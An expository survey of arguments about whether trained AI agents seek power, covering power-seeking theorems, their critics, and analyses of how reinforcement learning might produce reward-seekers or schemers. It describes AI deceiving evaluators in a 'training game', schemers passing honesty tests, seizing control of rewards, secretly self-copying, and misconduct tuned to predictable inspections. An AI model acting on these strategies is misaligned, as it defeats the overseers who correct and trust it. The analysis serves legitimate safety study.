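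Whether an agent tends to keep its options open depends on whether its target concerns outcomes or immediate actions. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five buttons. Suppose that only one of them avoids death, and that the agent picks the button with the highest immediate reward. One of the other four buttons has the highest reward under at least four times as many reward functions as the safe button does, so the agent usually dies. An agent this short-sighted tends to choose from the larger set of buttons, which can close off its future options.

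Turner and Tadepalli also considered a pure outcome reward that depends only on the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. Vastly more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so nearly all such rewards favour leaving. When the reward is instead the total value of the items the agent is carrying, such as keys and swords, their argument guarantees only that at least half of the ways of shuffling those values among the items make the agent leave. Developers' rewards are usually more like this item-based reward than one with a separate value for every screen, so the very large majority that favours leaving may not hold for them.

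The learner must also be able to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never managed to, so no reward for items could have made it go elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well enough to collect items all over the level. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that better training methods will produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

### Goals that training leaves open

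Training shapes an agent with one particular reward, so an argument about arbitrary rewards may no longer apply once the agent is trained. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked which goals remain possible after training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as its own reward function. A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal for it.

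An agent's behavior in training can fit more than one goal. In the video game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that ran there might have learned to value either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof has four steps:

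1. Rewards for states that the agent never visited have no effect on its behaviour in training. Shuffling those rewards therefore turns one compatible goal into another.
2. Take a compatible goal for which shutdown is best, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit indefinitely.
3. Shutdown pays only once, while the other state pays on every visit. If γ is high enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one, carrying on is now better.
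4. If n states qualify, every goal that favours shutdown has n distinct partners that favour carrying on. At least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown.

With three such states, the share is at least 75%. More states qualify when γ is higher. A state the agent can stay in qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

Besides the existence of a goal, the result assumes that training picks evenly among the compatible goals, the environment is finite, no reward is negative, γ is high, and no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Ruling out negative rewards excludes some ordinary cases. For example, an agent penalized slightly for every step it runs might do best by shutting down immediately. The result also depends on shutdown giving its reward only once. If that reward continued forever, as in Turner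 and colleagues' model, a state that takes longer to reach would not always be the better choice after the swap.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, argues that this work replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not necessarily optimise reward. Reward adjusts a network's weights through the policy gradient, which need not give the network a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, but its argument is about learned motives and is not a theorem.

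Krakovna and Kramar's proof also works the same way whether the developer scored only the final balance or inspected every email, because it shuffles only the rewards for states that training never reached. It therefore gives no reason to expect more power-seeking from outcome rewards than from process supervision. Any such difference would have to come from which compatible goals training tends to produce, and the proof assumes all of them are equally likely.

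### When the tendency predicts a choice

In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. It maximises the expected value of that outcome, with no step-by-step rewards. Its values are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, any assignment of values is possible, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

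How well this predicts a choice depends on how the options compare. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, a random agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to. If the position lets the agent improve its chances whatever it values, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Having extra money comes close to meeting this condition, with some idealisation. If the two positions lead to different outcomes, and one offers more only after those outcomes are relabelled, Tarsney proved in general only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the one that offers more.

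Most real choices involve trade-offs that none of these comparisons settles. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. The proof compares the ability to rule out one outcome with the ability to make one more likely. With four outcomes, for example, the agent could either eliminate one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

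| What the agent values | Expected value of eliminating one outcome | Expected value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the power to promote the one good outcome. Nobody can predict which power an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is.

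Trade-offs matter much less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than this, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The agent still has to compare a risky bid for power with what it can get safely. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.95 without a bid should refuse one with a 90% chance of success, while an agent that expects 0.1 should accept one with a 20% chance. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where many rivals make such bids risky.

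However, an agent in a simulation might have this chance on a small scale. If the shop's agent could get an administrator's password and set the final balance to any number, it would have near-absolute power over the only outcome its reward measures.

Power in Tarsney's sense does not always come at someone else's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would happily accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

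### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the use of these theorems to argue that AI will disempower humanity. That argument is that because power helps with many goals, many agents will pursue it, and that they will therefore pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He raises five challenges in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and develops some of them further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

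Thorstad points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. A defender can reply that the agent's values in these theorems already include everything it cares about, so a robbery that harms people leads to a worse outcome. That reply doesn't cover an aversion to the act itself. Tarsney allows for such aversions, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers usually know something about their agents, which weakens Tarsney's argument.

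The step from pursuing some power to pursuing enough to disempower humanity is much larger, and Thorstad notes that most people want money but very few want to rule the world. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power is the best reply, but it applies only to agents that have a real chance of getting such power. The more modest worry that agents trained on long tasks will acquire access they don't need does not depend on their seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

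Thorstad also objects that the theorems show only that agents keep options open or avoid shutdown, not that they take power from people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad also analyses, deals with resources directly. It divides the world into regions, and the agent assigns a value to the state of each. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it takes the resources there whenever doing so yields a net gain it can use elsewhere. If damaging the region could lose the agent at most c in value, it still takes them when the gain exceeds c.

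Thorstad answers that designers choose these values and could give a high one to the region where humans live. That is easy in the model, but a reward for the shop's final balance gives no value to anything outside the shop, including whether its suppliers stay solvent. The developer would have to add a large enough penalty for ruining suppliers.

Thorstad also argues that developers could easily remove the threat by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, most ways of shuffling the rewards make it the best destination, so agents would go there and stay. If real agents would instead treat all of Dreamland as one place, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

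The best reply is to count outcomes separately only if they earn different rewards. Sheep earn the shop's agent nothing, so they add no outcomes to the count, while a line of credit can add many because it can lead to many different balances. This keeps the basic idea but makes it less general, since somebody has to examine the reward and the environment to know which outcomes to count.

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's values shows little about how it will behave, because it acts on the values it has. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could have had the opposite values, but it isn't just luck that they don't. Designers likewise use some judgement in choosing rewards, which the theorems don't account for. Krakovna and Kramar offer the best reply, because training leaves an agent's values open in situations it never reached.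 However, their result depends on training being equally likely to produce each possibility, and a network that has learned general moral concepts might instead extend them sensibly to new cases.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to see why they shouldn't. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. Turner and Tadepalli's result partly answers the objection, since a sophisticated decision procedure can be retargetable too. A refusal in conversation is also weak evidence of how an agent whose training scored only its results will act during a long task. Thorstad acknowledges that an agent can understand a moral reason without being motivated by it, but insists that anyone who predicts catastrophe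 must argue that the motivation will be missing.

### What carries over to long tasks

Extra rewards along the way need not affect these results. The shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell described leave the best policy unchanged, so they would not change the number of reward functions for which the market is the best choice. A longer wait for the contract, however, makes the market less attractive whenever γ is below 1.

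The horizon also matters. With γ at 1, the agent has the rest of the year to benefit from an option it acquires in January. But the theorem about shutdown assumes that the agent runs forever. The shop's final balance is fixed on 31 December, so being shut down after that doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

If a developer trains an agent on a single task, whether a password or a line of credit helps depends on that task. The counting is more useful when one agent trains on many tasks, because the mix of tasks then takes the place of the random rewards. Suppose the contract that pays best varies from task to task, and the agent can always tell which contract that is. With three suppliers at the market, always going there earns 0.75γ on average, while always signing today earns 0.5. Training favours the market when γ is above 2/3 and discourages it when γ is lower.

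This assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. If it goes to the market and picks a supplier at random, it earns only 0.5γ, so it gains nothing from the wider choice and may lose some reward to the delay. Turner and colleagues describe an extreme case where a position counts as powerful only because of two valuable actions among an enormous number of useless ones. A learner would almost certainly never find those two actions.

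With γ at 0.9, going to the market is the better choice only once the agent can identify the best supplier there in more than about 22% of tasks, assuming it guesses in the rest. The same training could therefore discourage an agent from acquiring options at first, but encourage it to do so once it is skilled enough to use them.

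## From rewarded behaviour to lasting motives: the arguments about training

Suppose training has taught the shop's agent to take the wholesaler's password whenever it can. How it would behave in a hospital's supply department depends on what exactly it learned. It may have learned only a local habit of trying passwords on ordering systems. It may be reward-seeking, choosing actions because it expects them to score well in training. Or it may have a beyond-episode goal, a goal about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, such as controlling as much money as possible for as long as possible.

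All three can produce the same behaviour in the shop and earn the same reward, so the developer can't tell from the final balance which one they have created.

### Why good scores do not reveal the motive

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an influential version of this worry. Machine learning searches through many possible policies and keeps those that perform well. Once the search includes policies that understand the world, any policy that seeks influence will perform well, because performing well is a good way to get influence. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas few match what the developer intended. On the other hand, training changes a policy gradually, so the policy might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking policies would appear,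 but thought it very plausible that they would appear by default.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagined a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, mostly with human evaluators. Alex comes to understand how its training works and what its evaluators tend to get wrong. Honesty then earns it less reward whenever the evaluators are mistaken, so training pushes it to appear honest and to deceive them when that increases its reward. Cotra calls this playing the training game. Better evaluators and penalties for the deceptions they discover change which deceptions work. But honest obedience can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never meets a situation in which it could see that deception would earn more.

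This argument relies on rewards that depend on a judge's opinion and has little to do with the length of the task. An agent scored on its true bank balance, for example, has no evaluator to flatter. Cotra deliberately assumes that the company races to develop AI and takes only obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra adds that the motive might not matter. A sufficiently powerful Alex would have reason to seize control whether it wanted reward, which it could then fix at the maximum, or something else, because control brings security and resources. Like Tarsney's result on near-absolute power, this argument applies only to an agent with a good chance of success, and the motive still matters a great deal for weaker agents.

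*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* defines more carefully what it would mean for a network to have a goal. The network must represent outcomes it could influence, predict which plans lead to them, and consistently choose plans it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours. The paper describes an agent rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers then provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

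In that experiment, keys were useful only as a means, but the agent came to pursue them regardless. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it planned to get keys or had just learned to move towards them. The paper leaves open how far existing networks plan towards goals in its sense.

### How reinforcement learning differs from prediction

The argument that long tasks in particular produce lasting motives has three premises.

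**Pretraining is blind to consequences.** In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a huge collection of text. Training minimises

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The earlier tokens come from the text, and the model's predictions cannot change them. If the text is a shopkeeper's diary, Tuesday's entry is the same whatever the model predicts for Monday. The model therefore can't improve its score by steering Monday towards something that makes Tuesday easier to predict, and it gains nothing by acquiring resources. It may still imitate a greedy shopkeeper if the diary belonged to one.

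This insensitivity to later tokens applies to what the model writes, but not to all of its computation. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Two concepts of an "episode"* that pretraining encourages the network to do some calculations at one token that help it predict later ones.

Reinforcement learning takes an action's later effects into account. The agent's actions create the situations it meets next, and the policy gradient credits each action with the reward that comes later.

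**Longer tasks give more weight to instrumental effects.** In a year-long task, a purchase in January may matter mostly for what it lets the agent do in the summer. It also matters how much of the training is reinforcement learning and how much general problem-solving the tasks require. A fixed routine for restocking shelves, for example, is unlikely to carry over to a hospital.

The argument's conclusion is that this training turns agents into consequentialists, which choose actions for their expected results, and that consequentialists seek power for the reasons the theorems are meant to capture.

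The premises are sound, but they don't fully support the conclusion. They describe what information the training algorithm uses, and an algorithm that uses the consequences of actions can still produce a network that doesn't take them into account. *Physics of RL* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a network memorises a good action for every situation in training and earns high reward without any concept of reward. Long tasks do make it harder to succeed by memorising, because a year of 2,000 turns rarely unfolds the same way twice. Memorised responses therefore cover less of the task, and planning becomes more valuable.

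Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a stronger claim about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, an AI can get the ability to found and run innovative companies for years from only two sources. It can imitate skilled people, which also gives it their restraint, or it can search for actions that bring about the results it wants. An AI that learns by searching will use any means that works unless someone finds a way to prevent this. Even the aim of making a person happy could lead it to drug that person by force.

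Byrnes argues that imitation can't take an AI arbitrarily far beyond what people already know, and that superintelligence will therefore have to rely on searching for what gets results and will be ruthless by default. The argument is mainly about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. In February 2026, Byrnes held that language models got their abilities almost entirely from imitation.

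Commenters pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training. They also suggested that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like aims as it gets better at achieving results. People pursue results too, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts that developers don't know how to reproduce. Byrnes also doubts that models can imitate how people learn. A model might convincingly imitate someone who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, but not the month of learning, at least for a subject absent from its training data.

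On Byrnes's view, a language model should become more ruthless if reinforcement learning comes to supply most of its ability. This prediction would fail if the model stayed considerate even where it could gain by being ruthless. That would mean something the model learned by imitation had survived reinforcement learning.

### Habits and starting character

A rival view, associated with Alex Turner, is that reward shapes an agent without becoming the agent's goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that learns to pick up rubbish. Part of its network detects rubbish near the centre of its view and starts a grabbing routine. Reward strengthens the connection between detecting and grabbing, but nothing in that connection refers to reward. Similarly, the shop's agent could have a connection that starts a login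 attempt whenever a password appears in an email.

The order of events also matters on this view. If an inspector catches the agent cheating several times early in training, the agent may stop trying that kind of cheat and never discover the subtler version that would have earned a reward.

Habits can still do harm. An agent that tries every password it sees would be dangerous in a hospital. But if the hospital kept its passwords out of sight, an agent with only this habit would not try to get in, while one whose goal was access would look for another way. Some failures in long tasks may happen simply because the agent has become incoherent, and reflect neither a habit nor a goal.

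A model also starts reinforcement learning with a character of sorts, learned from human writing and from worked examples of good behaviour. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how that starting point could decide which motive wins. In its simplest model, the agent picks among a few options, and training changes the score behind each option's probability in proportion to

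(probability of the option) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the agent at first fails 90% of the time. It succeeds 6% of the time because it is trying to help and 4% of the time because it is trying to score well, and every success earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.1. The push on helping is 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054, and the push on trying to score well is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. Training strengthens both motives, but strengthens the more common one faster.

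| Overall success rate | Share of successes that come from trying to help |
|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 60% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

Both motives earned the same reward, yet one ends up dominant, partly through luck. In Geodesic's simulations, options that started out equally likely could end up with very different probabilities because of which one the agent happened to try first.

The result changes when the unwanted option earns more. Geodesic gives honest work an average reward of 0.8, because the agent can solve only 80% of the tasks, and gives cheating a reward of 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the agent learns honest work first, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. In this model, a good starting character can therefore decide what the agent learns when the rewards are equal, but can only delay cheating when cheating earns more. Real agents may stay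 honest, because training runs are finite and an agent that never tries a cheat is never rewarded for it.

Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave this way, but they do show how hard it can be to tell motives apart during training. When the researchers varied the starting mix of two motives that produce similar behaviour in training, the runs were indistinguishable throughout training and diverged only in new situations.

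### Which motives reinforcement learning selects

Mallen and Shlegeris try to bring these views into one framework, the behavioural selection model. They treat an agent as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions. A motive is a pattern that supports whatever actions the agent believes will lead to a particular result. To predict which patterns survive, they draw a causal diagram that runs from the agent's actions, through reward, to each pattern's influence after deployment. They then ask whether acting on a given motive would cause training to strengthen it.

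Three kinds of motive do as well as possible on this test:

| Type | Why it scores well in the shop | What it might do in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker: wants reward, or something else that closely causes its own selection | A high balance earns reward | Whatever it expects the hospital's developers to reward |
| Schemer: wants something that its selection makes possible, such as wealth decades from now | A high balance gets it deployed | Works well while it gains power for later use |
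| Mixture of narrower motives | Its separate habits and aims happen to fit the shop | Depends on which of them the hospital triggers |

The same framework separates two kinds of power-seeking that look alike. In the first, an agent may gather resources because they raise the shop's balance, which then earns reward. Wanting resources is not enough to earn the highest reward, since an agent that simply liked having stock would keep it when it should sell. In the second, a schemer seeks reward in the shop to gain long-term power, which is at the other end of the diagram because an agent can gain it after training has selected it and a developer has deployed it. Seeing an agent build up reserves in training therefore doesn't show that it wants power afterwards.

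Developers can try to tell reward-seekers from schemers with an honest test, in which they credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it, while an agent that cares more about being deployed refuses. If the developers keep retraining until their agents pass, they remove the reward-seekers but may keep any schemers skilled enough to go unnoticed.

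Which motive develops depends on more than how well it scores. Schemers are favoured by the fact that very many long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme. However, a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, while an agent acting from habit doesn't need to. A schemer that never has reason to do anything but earn reward might also lose its original goal and become a plain reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris compare these considerations to the prior in Bayesian reasoning, the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. They expect real agents to fall short of the best possible score because training won't optimise them that thoroughly. They don't put numbers on the prior, so the model doesn't predict which of the three types is most likely.

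In this model, process supervision leaves the selection pressure in favour of schemers unchanged. If reward no longer depends on outcomes, motives aimed at those outcomes lose their advantage, but a schemer will take whatever steps the judge rewards, because it still needs to be selected. Process supervision might make scheming less likely in ways the model leaves out, for instance if the judge can read reasoning that the agent does not know how to disguise.

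### Why varied training may favour a general motive

A mixture of habits needs a new habit for each new kind of task. Mallen and Shlegeris expect this weakness to favour general motives when training is varied enough, though a few habits might suffice if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. Sort every attempt at a task into those where the agent reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't. The expected reward is then

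E[R] = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does (its reward-seeking skill), and L is its average reward when it doesn't (its local skill). This has the same form as the equation for the optional action X, so the push on reward-seeking is

p(1 − p) × (S − L)

The difference is that S and L also change. Each skill improves faster the more often the agent takes the corresponding approach.

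Suppose reward-seeking attempts always succeed (S = 1), other attempts succeed 20% of the time (L = 0.2), and the agent reasons about reward in 1% of attempts (p = 0.01). The push on reward-seeking is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.008. If local skill has its own log-odds and is equally easy to adjust, the push on it is (1 − p) × L(1 − L), or about 0.16. Local skill therefore initially grows about 20 times as fast as reward-seeking, and it may close the gap in success rates before reward-seeking has spread.

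Now suppose the agent trains in 100 different environments, and that learning to think about reward in one carries over fully to the others, while local skills don't carry over at all.

| | 1 environment | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Total push on reward-seeking | 0.008 | 0.79 |
| Push on local skill in each environment | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Training now reinforces reward-seeking more strongly because every environment contributes to it. If the agent initially reasoned about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, the same reinforcement would take about 1,000 environments. Similarly, in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, a tendency that starts out rarer needs more varied training before it becomes dominant.

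Even in one environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves much faster with practice.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that reward-seeking helps on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that is thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* calls this last assumption probably unrealistic. When the model appeared in March 2026, nobody had tested it on real training runs.

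A commenter raised the more basic objection that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should strengthen any general trait that helps, including careful checking and plain competence. In the model, a general motive can beat many local habits, but which general motive wins depends on what each adds to the reward.

These equations don't include the length of the task, so a thousand varied five-minute tasks might do more to produce a reward-seeker than one year-long shop task repeated a thousand times. *Physics of RL* notes that the same analysis could describe other patterns that help in enough environments, including instrumental power-seeking. If getting access early helps in shops, laboratories and software projects, training on all three could produce a more general tendency to get access than training on shops alone.

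### Goals that outlast the episode

An agent can act from habit or seek reward without caring what happens after the shop's books close. Carlsmith examines how an agent might come to care about that. He defines the incentivised episode as the period over which training penalises an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. This may differ from what the developer calls an episode. For example, a developer might have many agents play 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last one. Each game looks like an episode, but the selection favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to do well in the last.

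No gradient can depend on events that haven't happened yet, so training that runs from January to July can't directly penalise an agent for ignoring what happens in August. Training may even penalise a longer-term goal. If a shop agent is rewarded for its year-end cash balance but cares about next year, it might spend cash in December on stock for January and earn less reward.

A long-term goal can still survive training if it rarely reduces the agent's reward. Carlsmith's example is an agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes or to want coins for all time, and both goals could lead it to collect the same coins. Similarly, evolution never selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects. Carlsmith concedes that the longer-term goal might even earn more reward, because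 it could be simpler and leave more of the network free for finding coins. Later events don't affect training, which rules out one source of pressure towards long-term goals, but not every source.

The same reasoning applies to an episode of five minutes and to one of a year, since neither can reward an agent for what happens centuries afterwards. Later in the same report, though, Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. An agent trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so a long-term goal needs fewer new abilities to become useful. Carlsmith finds it more speculative that such training also leads the agent to think more about matters beyond the episode, which could then become the object of a new goal. He also has a vague sense that an agent that cares about a whole year is more likely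 to extend its concern indefinitely than one that cares about five minutes. But he can't justify it, and "a month" doesn't seem a more complicated idea than "five minutes".

Longer episodes carry another risk, even if the agent has no goals beyond the episode. A reward-seeker whose episode lasts a month has reason to join an attempt to seize control of its rewards if doing so will bring it more reward within the month, so its behaviour starts to resemble a schemer's.

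Developers might also use short episodes to instil long-term aims on purpose. Training a company's agent on many real years of profit would take too long, so the developer could instead use non-myopic approval, rewarding each day's work by how much a judge expects it to add to profit years later.

The agent might learn to impress the judge. If the judge is good enough, the agent might instead come to care about long-term profit itself. The developer would then have deliberately created a beyond-episode goal, and the length of the episode would not limit how far ahead that goal reached. Carlsmith worries that a judge's forecasts would be less discriminating than real results. The judge might see that a plan will probably make money in three years but miss the harm it will do to everyone else. An agent that cared about avoiding this harm and one that didn't would then earn the same reward.

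### Whether hidden misconduct has time to pay

Byrnes argues that rewards based only on an agent's visible behaviour make matters worse, because they can punish only the misconduct that someone detects. A penalty for lying is then, in effect, a penalty for getting caught. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly warns that penalising misbehaviour rewards subtler misbehaviour. In the shop, an auditor who always catches forged invoices but never reads the emails would discourage forgery but leave deceitful emails as profitable as before.

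Oversight doesn't have to catch every forgery if the penalty for those it catches is large enough and the agent can't tell which invoices the auditor will check. If the agent can tell, training can teach it to forge only the unchecked ones. How many forgeries an overseer can safely miss therefore depends largely on how well the agent can predict inspections.

Even when misconduct goes undetected, training reinforces it only if it raises the reward within the training horizon. Suppose an agent could secretly copy itself to an outside computer, earn money there for six months, and use the money to help with its work. If its training tasks last an hour, none of that money arrives in time to affect its reward, and the steps it spends on copying itself are wasted. Short tasks therefore give some protection even where nobody is watching. Developers weaken that protection when they lengthen the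 tasks, especially if the agent can affect the real world during an episode.

Byrnes has a partial answer, because the limit applies to what training directly rewards. An agent that plans might pursue an aim it learned in hour-long tasks through a scheme that takes six months, just as the agent that learned to want gold coins in ten-minute episodes might want them forever. Short horizons remove the direct reward for such schemes, but an agent could still think of one and see a reason to carry it out.

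## Evolution as a comparison: selection by reproductive success

People are the usual example of agents whose goals differ from the standard that shaped them. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, yet few people make having offspring their overriding aim. They want food, safety, affection, money and respect. If selection on results alone gave people a lasting desire for resources and status, training on results alone might give AI agents the same desire. Whether it would depends on which part of evolution corresponds to which part of training, and people who dispute the comparison often disagree about this.

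### Lifetimes as episodes

In the simplest version, a lifetime is an episode and the number of surviving offspring is the outcome reward. Suppose a share p of a population has a trait X. Animals with X leave w₁ surviving offspring on average, animals without it leave w₀, and the average for the whole population is w̄. If offspring always inherit the trait, its share changes in one generation by

Δp = p(1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / w̄

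Apart from the division by w̄, this has the same form as the push that training gives to an optional action, with offspring in place of reward. Neither depends on how the better results came about. For example, a bird that steals twigs from a neighbour's nest benefits from them as much as a bird that gathers its own.

Other animals can penalize stealing, even though natural selection has no judge. If the neighbour fights back and injures the thief, stealing lowers the thief's expected number of offspring, just as an auditor's fine lowers the shop agent's score.

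The training formula gives the change in an action's log-odds, whereas the selection formula gives the change in a trait's share of the population, so a rare trait spreads more easily than a rare action. A trait that gives an animal 10% more offspring can go from 1% of a population to half of it in about 48 generations.

A bigger difference is that animals also learn during their lives. Genes change only between generations, but a brain learns from its own reward signals, such as the taste of food or the pain of a burn. Both reproductive success and these signals therefore shape an animal's behaviour, whereas the shop's agent learns only from the December balance.

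### Why enjoying food can beat wanting offspring

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out when an animal that wants only offspring is not ideal, even if surviving offspring are all that counts.

In their model, an agent gets one opportunity, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it refuses, with probability q. The agent doesn't know these numbers, but noisy signals give it an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it also gets an enjoyment y from the meal itself, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts when

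y + δ > 0

Selection favours the value of y that leads to the most successes. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that this value satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and refusing really are equally good on average. If its estimates are right in these close cases, the best y is zero and the agent should care only about success. If it tends to underestimate the value of eating in close cases, some enjoyment of food corrects the mistake.

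In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The chance of success without the meal, q, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1, which tells it nothing. The best enjoyment is then 1/3. Working through the model gives these success rates:

| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cares only about success | 50% |
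| Also enjoys eating (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Knows q exactly | 55.6% |

Enjoying food makes up a little less than half of what the agent loses through ignorance.

Evolution could in principle give the agent better knowledge instead, but that would take a far longer search through random mutations than evolving a taste. If some animals happen to like carrots more than others do, selection keeps whichever taste works best, and none of the animals has to know about vitamin A. Animals can't easily learn which nutrients help, because births are too rare to show them. In 2001 the economist Arthur Robson gave a related reason for evolved tastes, arguing that an agent rewarded only by descendants would have too small a sample to learn from.

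Delay matters in this model because it makes consequences hard to know. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. If the shop's agent can work out how a line of credit will affect its December balance, a taste for credit adds nothing to its score. It will get credit when that helps and stop when it no longer does, whereas an agent with a built-in taste for credit might keep going. The model therefore predicts such tastes mainly in agents with poor foresight.

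The best strength of a drive also depends on how reliable the agent's judgement is. Suppose the true benefit of accepting averages a + b × δ, where δ is the agent's estimate of the benefit and a small b means that the estimate is only weakly related to the true benefit. The best enjoyment is then a/b. If a is 0.1, the best enjoyment is 0.1 when b is 1 and 0.5 when b is 0.2. At 0.5, the agent accepts even when it expects accepting to cut its chance of success by 40 percentage points. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an extreme case, since nobody can decide to stop for more than a few seconds.

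Selection by reproductive success also explains why a drive might depend on what is in view. People can leave cashews in the pantry but find it hard to ignore a bowl of them on the table. An animal may have good information about the dangers of a hunt but poor information about whether it can safely skip a meal in front of it. Selection can then favour a stronger urge to eat when food is visible. An AI agent might likewise learn to use any password it sees without learning to search for passwords.

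The model shows how drives for intermediate things could help an agent that can't foresee the results of its actions. It doesn't show that any particular human drive arose this way.

### A computer search for useful rewards

Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested a similar idea in simulation in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They defined an agent's fitness as the amount of food it ate in its lifetime, separate from the reward it learned from. Then they searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness.

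In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In a harder version, both boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating and gave a smaller penalty for opening a box while hungry (−0.01) than for other hungry moments (−0.05). Agents with this reward function opened the empty boxes and learned the way to them, so they were ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

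In the second experiment, the agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it couldn't see until it reached the worm's square. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned its moves with a model of the world that wrongly predicted food where it had found food before.

| What the agent found rewarding | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
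|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and actions it had not tried recently there (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

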